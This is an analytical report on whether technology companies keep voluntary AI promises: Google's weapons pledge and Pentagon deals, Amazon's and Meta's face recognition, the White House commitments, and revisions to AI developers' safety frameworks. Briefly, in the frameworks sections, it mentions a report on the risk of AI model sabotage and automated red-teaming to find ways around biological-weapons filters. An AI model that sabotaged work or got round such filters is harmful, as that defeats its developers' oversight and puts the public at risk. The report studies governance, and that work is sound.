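The search judgment against Google and Meta's settlement over teenagers each bind the company for years, and a judge or the states can enforce them. Technology companies have also made voluntary promises about AI. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons but dropped the promise in 2025. Amazon stopped police from using its face recognition in 2020 and says the halt is still in place, though it is narrower than it sounds. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021 but has since brought the technology back for other purposes.

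### Google's weapons pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner, and its software analysed drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

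Google withdrew from Maven that year, and in June it published seven principles for AI and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

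The pledge restrained Google at first. Later in 2018 the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by the former Google researcher Alex Turner, attributes that decision to the principles.

The wording left room for disagreement, however. A program that finds vehicles in drone video could help kill people, but its maker could argue that its principal purpose is sorting images. Google also reserved the right to change its commitments. In 2018 it promised "a willingness to adapt", and a later edition of Google's *AI Principles* ended the list of exclusions with the words "this list may evolve". An escape clause normally states when a company may relax its promise, but Google's only condition was that its experience should deepen.

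On 4 February 2025 Google removed its whole list of AI uses it had promised to avoid. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, does not mention weapons. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that the benefits of its work substantially outweigh the risks. In 2018 it had also promised to weigh benefits against risks, but had ruled out weapons regardless of the benefits.

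The post's main reason was global competition. Google said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave a second reason in an interview reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that powerful models were now widely available, so the technology was no longer in the hands of a few companies. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that Google's values had not changed.

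The argument about availability is serious, because a refusal achieves little if the customer can buy something similar elsewhere. But it also applied in 2018, when the data company Palantir soon replaced Google on Maven.

### What Google has done since

Five months after the change, Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records obtained through a lawsuit. It shows that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

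That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini model. Daily users rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Much of this use is probably office work, which the 2018 pledge would have allowed.

Google took the bigger step on 27 April 2026, when it amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) includes the company's confirmation. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may use the technology for "any lawful government purpose".

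The contract reportedly states that Google's AI should not be used for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But another reported clause, which Reuters could not verify, gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

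Turner, who resigned over the deal, argues that the phrase "should not" binds nobody. The veto clause, if the report is accurate, supports that reading. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned, told the BBC that Google also seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deploys its AI. Google replied that it reviews every public-sector contract through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews.

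Google's review sometimes leads it to refuse work. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026)). But reviewers need to know what the customer wants to build. Under a contract for any lawful purpose, Google learns very little about that in advance, and secrecy may prevent it from finding out later.

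The 2018 pledge might not have stopped the classified deal, because Gemini answers questions, writes code and summarises documents, and injuring people is not its principal purpose. The drafters had in mind software built for a particular military task, as Maven's was, but a general-purpose model can do many of those tasks without being designed for them. Google might still have refused the deal, because in 2018 it read its principles broadly enough to give up a general cloud contract.

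The staff who had forced Google to make the pledge could not preserve it. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that the main organised protest in 2026 was an open letter with around a thousand signatures. Turner also tried to persuade a few senior people whom Google could not easily replace, and drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, which Google's policy staff never assessed for Hassabis. Resignations continued into October, when the engineer Sofia Liguori left over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

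### What became of Maven

Maven grew without Google, and Palantir's contract for it passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which forces could strike them. In army exercises, about 20 people using it matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a permanent programme with its own budget line.

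Maven has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. Anthropic's terms barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in early 2026 the company refused the Pentagon's demand to replace these limits with "any lawful use". The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google's Gemini is among the models that could replace Claude, though CSIS found it unclear which, if any, would. If the Pentagon chose Gemini, Google would return to the project that prompted its pledge.

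### Amazon and the police

Amazon's cloud business sells Rekognition, software that can search for a face in a collection of photos. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, the company announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the software, saying this would give Congress time to pass rules. Researchers had found that Rekognition made more mistakes with darker-skinned people, particularly women, but Amazon never accepted that it was biased (TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*).

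Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's halt to police use of its facial recognition software "nothing more than a public relations stunt" and predicted in Fortune (2020) that the company would spend the year improving the software and lobbying for weak rules. Congress passed no rules. Amazon could have let the moratorium end, but in May 2021 it extended the halt "until further notice" (Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021)). Amazon gave no reason (Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*).

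Amazon gave up fairly little by keeping its promise. IBM had left the face-recognition business the same week, and Microsoft had said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law, so Amazon's largest competitors were not taking its customers. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI.

Amazon's halt covers less than the headlines suggested. Amazon later specified in its cloud terms that the halt applies to police departments' use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to look for missing people. From the start, Amazon also exempted organisations such as Marinus Analytics, which supplies police with tools against human trafficking (Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*).

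It is unclear whether Amazon has kept its promise when it comes to federal agencies. The Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images and video. The FBI declined to tell Computer Weekly whether it could use the face features. Amazon denied having relaxed the halt and pointed out that Rekognition does many things unrelated to faces. In Britain, a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had sold the service to police there, which Amazon disputes (Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*). Neither episode proves a breach, but both show how hard it is for outsiders to check a promise when the company decides what it means and holds the customer records.

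Amazon also offers face recognition through Ring, the home-camera company it owns. In December 2025 Ring launched a feature called Familiar Faces in the United States. Owners who turn it on can name up to 50 people, and the camera then tells them who is at the door. Ring's reason was convenience, since owners get fewer alerts about their own families. To recognize the people an owner has named, the camera has to scan everyone who approaches, including people who never agreed to it. Ring did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which have stricter laws on face data.

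Police can't search these faces themselves, and Amazon has said it could not produce a list of every place where Ring cameras had seen a given person. But police can ask nearby camera owners for video through a Ring service introduced in 2025, and the moratorium doesn't stop them from running a clip through another company's face recognition software. Amazon never promised to keep face recognition out of Ring, so it hasn't broken a promise.

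### Meta's faces

In November 2021 Meta shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photos and said it would delete more than a billion users' face templates (numerical descriptions that software uses to compare faces). Meta cited society's growing concerns about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over the system under Illinois's privacy law, which must have influenced the decision.

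Meta did not promise to give up face recognition. Meta named uses in its announcement that it still thought worthwhile, such as helping people get back into locked accounts. It kept the underlying software and the photos, so it could make new templates fairly easily if it changed its mind. Deleting the templates made restarting harder, but probably not by much.

Meta began using facial recognition again in October 2024, in tests against scams. Fraudsters often use a celebrity's picture in adverts for fake investments. When Meta's systems flag an advert as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with the celebrity's profile pictures. Meta says it deletes the face data immediately afterwards, whether or not there is a match. It also began letting people recover hacked accounts with a video selfie. In 2025 it extended both uses to Britain and the European Union.

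These uses are close to the exceptions Meta described in 2021, and they don't rebuild a face database of ordinary users. Plans for its smart glasses would go much further. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was working on a feature, called Name Tag internally, that would let wearers identify people and get information about them. The company was considering limits, such as recognising only people the wearer was connected to or people with public accounts. According to an internal document, Meta expected the political situation to distract the groups most likely to object. Meta said it was still considering its options.

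The original objection would apply more strongly to the glasses. The old system suggested names for friends in uploaded photos, whereas a wearer could use the glasses to identify someone walking past, who may not know it has happened.

### The White House commitments

Three famous promises are a poor sample, for the same reason that Purdue and Boeing are. The best systematic evidence concerns eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

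In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored each of the 16 companies using only what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

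The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

| Area | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no such models; the eight that did averaged 84% |
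| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored above 67% |

(Wang and colleagues also give the average for protecting weights as 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with their figures for individual companies.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish information on just one of the eight commitments, and secrecy is sometimes sensible, since details of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Other scores are probably too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messages make abuse harder to detect. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed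 what companies did. Every company reported what its models can do, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

The commitments have no fixed end date. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, which leaves open whose regulations count and how much they must cover. If only a general federal law counts, the commitments still apply, because Congress has not passed one on advanced AI. A company could argue that European or state rules have already replaced some of them. President Trump's repeal of his predecessor's executive order on AI did not cancel the commitments, but no official is responsible for checking that companies keep them.

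The scope is also unclear. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which it said included GPT-4. This could mean a fixed threshold, which dozens of models have since passed, or a moving one that only the newest leading model would pass. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments by leading developers as the weakest in design, but also as the rules that operate in practice for the most capable systems.

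### Sorting the promises

The four-question test was designed for remedies that someone else imposes, so it fits these cases imperfectly. The table omits the question of whether the same company is involved, because the answer is yes in every case, and covers the other three.

| Promise | Did the harm return? | Same method? | Still in force? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons | Unclear, because the work is classified | No, general models replaced software made for drone video | No, Google removed it in 2025 | Early termination, but by the company itself |
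| Amazon, police face recognition | Not proven for police; Ring scans faces for homeowners | No | Yes, by Amazon's account | Return in new form, if the harm is scanning people without consent |
| Meta, Facebook face recognition | Only in narrow uses so far | Similar technology, different purpose | The old system remains closed | Return in new form, if the glasses launch |
| White House commitments | The study did not measure harm | Not applicable | Yes, on a narrow reading | Possible breach during the term, unproven |

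None of the four is a return after expiry. Amazon's halt was the only one with a set end date, and Amazon extended it.

### Ending a promise and letting an order expire

Google's pledge to limit its uses of AI lasted six years and eight months, longer than the six-year term of the search judgment against it. Voluntary commitments don't always end sooner than court orders, but a company can end its own commitment without a court's permission.

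A court would have taken Hassabis's reasons for changing the principles seriously. The spread of powerful models since 2018 was arguably the kind of significant change that the Boston jail ruling requires. But a judge would also have asked whether the new terms were suitably tailored to that change. Hassabis talked mainly about defending against cyber and biological attacks, and it's hard to see why that required Google to delete its limits on surveillance as well as weapons. Nobody could make Google justify the deletion, and it needed only a blog post to change the policy.

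A court order's end date gives people notice, whereas Google's employees and critics had no date to prepare for. But a court order can expire without anyone having to defend the result, as Meta's housing settlement did, while Google had to change its promise publicly and Hassabis had to explain the change to reporters. A company can attract less attention by leaving its promise in place and interpreting it narrowly.

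After the search judgment expires, the government can still act on earlier breaches of it, but if Google broke its weapons pledge before 2025, no court would punish it for that alone. The FTC would also have little to act on, because openly withdrawing a promise isn't deception.

Anthropic's limits lasted under pressure partly because the Pentagon had accepted them as contract terms, which gave a voluntary promise some legal force, and needed the company's agreement to remove them. But the contract bound only one supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

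## How durable are AI developers' safety frameworks?

Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are their policies on testing for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks are more detailed than Google's weapons pledge and have no end date, but each developer can rewrite its own. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times in three years.

### How a framework works

A safety framework links four things. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with a basic science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. A test measures how close a model is to the threshold. A required safeguard is a protection the developer must have ready when a model reaches it, such as filters that block questions about weapons, or security that makes the model's weights hard to steal. The consequence is what the developer will do if the safeguard isn't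 ready, such as delaying a release or pausing training.

A model could pass a test and become dangerous before the next one, so Anthropic's first policy included a margin. It measured growth in "effective compute", which is the increase in computing power multiplied by the improvement in training efficiency. Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and to design the tests so that a model that passed would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. A model that only just passed would then still be about 1.5-fold short of the threshold at the next test.

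In Meta's housing settlement, the Justice Department had to agree to the targets and an outside firm checked the results. Under a safety framework, the developer sets the threshold, designs and runs the tests, and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If a required safeguard proves too expensive, the developer can also change the requirement.

Anthropic's framework seems to have affected what the company did. In May 2025 it activated safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include software that screens questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards, and acted as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) credits the framework with pushing it to build better filters, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own.

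Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and from 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking a weapon were more likely to trick the public version of a model than to steal its weights. That is plausible, but the company relaxed the standard just before first applying it.

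### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. A footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The footnote's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

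Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, made the escape clause much wider. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would press the US government to regulate. The 2023 clause would almost never have applied, but the new one could apply in ordinary competition, because in a close race some rival is often about to reach the next threshold.

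Version 2 also softened what Anthropic had to do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of successive versions of these frameworks, compares the old and new wording. Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve substitute measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's summary of the changes didn't mention this one.

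Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company to pause training if a model in development became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security wasn't in place. It also still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four lapses on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and others weren't designed to provide the sixfold margin. The company had also replaced one set of tests without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this added much risk, which is surely true of the three-day delay.

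In two of the four cases, though, Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate how further development would affect a model. Its reasons were sensible, as the short interval had led to rushed testing and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably.

### Version 3

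On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which drops the implied promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards, but stronger protections, including security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights, now appear only as recommendations to the industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

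Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its rivals do. If it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development if necessary until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all developers of such models can make that case, it will match its competitors' protections, with delays if needed. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, but it now starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do or if it is well ahead.

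Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The old policy had required a written case that the risks were under control once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this point, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under version 3.0, two weeks later, the lowest remaining threshold for AI research was much higher, and would be reached only by a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

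The timing looks bad, but Anthropic did some of the work. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 of its safety framework introduced Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's public models and some internal ones, and explain why it decided to go ahead. If that decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

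Version 3.0 also requires a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they aren't hard commitments. It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of deadline.

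### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company keeps its promise to pause while rivals that made no such promise continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted in version 3.0 that this had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

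According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. The evidence also rarely settled whether a model had crossed one. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

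Anthropic's two other reasons were that federal regulation had not arrived as it had hoped and that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND concluded that nobody can yet achieve the highest of its five security levels for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

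Williams and Freund were initially negative about version 3.0 because they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and a pause would have been a convincing sign that the company thought the danger was serious. A report concluding that the risk is too high, but that release is justified anyway, will attract less attention. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

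They also report complaints that Anthropic had let people think the promise was firmer than it was. This criticism seems fair, because the promise was in the first sentence of the policy's summary and the escape clause was in a footnote.

Williams and Freund still came to see Anthropic's decision to drop its promise more positively. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer because it is honest. They had never thought a pause very likely. Their support depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

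Honesty is a good reason to admit that a promise was conditional, but a weaker reason to drop the promise before anyone had tested it. Version 2 would have required Anthropic to decide that a particular rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then make its case to the government. Version 3.0 removes that requirement. But if Anthropic was never going to pause, the old wording falsely reassured governments and the public.

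Anthropic has since addressed one of their complaints, that a company worried about its rivals should campaign harder for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, calls for legislation to require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and to limit the speed of AI development. Amodei also writes that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

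### The rules now in force

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Under this version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences.

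The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July. It is now crossed if AI models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way likely to cause further acceleration.

The July revision settled that the threshold isn't crossed if AI speeds up research but overall progress doesn't accelerate. For example, effective compute might once have grown ninefold a year but would now grow only threefold without AI's help. If AI keeps growth at ninefold, it has doubled the pace, since two years of threefold growth also make nine, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that this trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway improvement. The company stated the change openly, and it is a reasonable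 reading of the original aim, but it also means AI could be doing much of the work of AI research without crossing the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had judged the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the statement to the commission is about where the research is heading.

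METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports and pursue its roadmap goals, such as security research and keeping records of all its critical development work. It must also get an outside review if it removes important information from a report on a model that has crossed the threshold. It has to delay development only in the two situations that depend on rivals, but it can also choose to delay. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*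 that the company held back its newest model for six weeks in late November to improve its protections.

Outside review also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

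### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 has two danger levels, High and Critical, and lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

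| Framework | What would let the company relax | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | To announce it, stay safer than the rival and not add meaningfully to the risk |
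| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Nothing needed, because the stronger safeguards apply only in certain circumstances | To keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever rivals do |

OpenAI's clause is better drafted than Anthropic's 2024 version because it depends on a release, which everyone can see, whereas Anthropic's could depend on a prediction about a rival's progress. But OpenAI's conditions offer the least protection when the danger is greatest. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the second condition with very weak ones. The third would also be easier to meet, because anyone who wanted to misuse a dangerous model could already get one.

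Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Version 3.0 of its framework added a provision that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released.

OpenAI openly announced its clause on rivals, but its 12-item list of changes in version 2 omitted at least two other changes. The trial version had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when releasing models, while version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside testing. Version 2 also added a footnote stating that smaller or modified copies of a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. About 13 months later, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so its commitments are no longer all in one document.

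### Counting the changes

Examples like these could be unrepresentative, so Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to count every change. For a study dated September 2026, Zhu collected 43 versions from all twelve developers that have published a framework, along with any explanations they had published for their revisions. Only seven developers had at least two numbered or dated versions to compare, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through their 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

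Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly the company was committed, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

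- Meta announced one weakening plainly. Its list of changes said that the response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- DeepMind partly announced another. One threshold had described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and the new version compared progress only with "historical rates". DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its thresholds, without mentioning that it had removed the number.
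- OpenAI's change to outside access was silent.

This gives two ways to measure silent revision:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Companies had published some explanation for eight of the 12 pairs. Those eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and omitted changes, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only omitted changes, is 30% (118 of 392). The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no explanation for them.

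Zhu also found that 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

| Revision | Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
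| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (a South Korean internet company), 2024 to 2.0 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions combined | 65% | No explanation | No explanation |

The 75% figure covers only changes to commitments that already existed, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of all changes weakened the frameworks. It leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added, a third of them in Meta's revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks would fall to about 48%. That would understate the weakening, since some additions replace a firm promise with a vaguer one.

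Longer explanations of changes weren't much more complete. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length and fully announced 28 of 86 changes. For example, it didn't mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. DeepMind fully announced 14 of 27 changes in 358 words. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight pairs are too few to be sure.

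Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as the subject of a strengthening, but were less likely to make clear what they had changed. Zhu does not claim that they meant to hide anything, and the people who write these explanations may prefer to describe what is new.

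### How far to trust the count

The study's main weakness is that nobody independently checked Zhu's judgements. Claude made a first pass through the commitments under Zhu's instructions, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. The checks were further runs of Claude, including two other Claude models, so the results would not reveal a blind spot that Zhu and Claude shared. Zhu designed the rules and also had a hypothesis about what they would show. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was one of the companies under study.

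The models and Zhu mostly agreed about which changes were material and about their direction. They agreed much less about whether a company had announced a change. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's decisions, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The disagreements were mostly about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly.

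The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate barely moved, from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more reliable, although it counts a company that named the general subject of a change as if it had said nothing.

The rate also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company rewrites a section containing five commitments and announces the change in one line, Zhu can count several silent changes. Counting by section gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another. Leaving out these mixed cases reduces the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

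A count also treats every change as equally important. Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework at least every 12 months instead of every six counts the same as Anthropic's removal of a commitment to delete model weights. The study therefore can't show how much weaker the frameworks became overall. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI companies are worse than others at explaining changes to their rules. "Silent" means only that the company didn't explain the change. The new version was public in nearly every case, so a patient reader could have compared it with the old one.

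Still, the finding that developers mostly loosened their existing commitments is fairly solid. It holds in nine of the 12 pairs, and the share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

### Does the law fix this?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a "material modification", a term the law doesn't define, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law therefore gives these frameworks some legal force, but only in the version the developer has most recently chosen.

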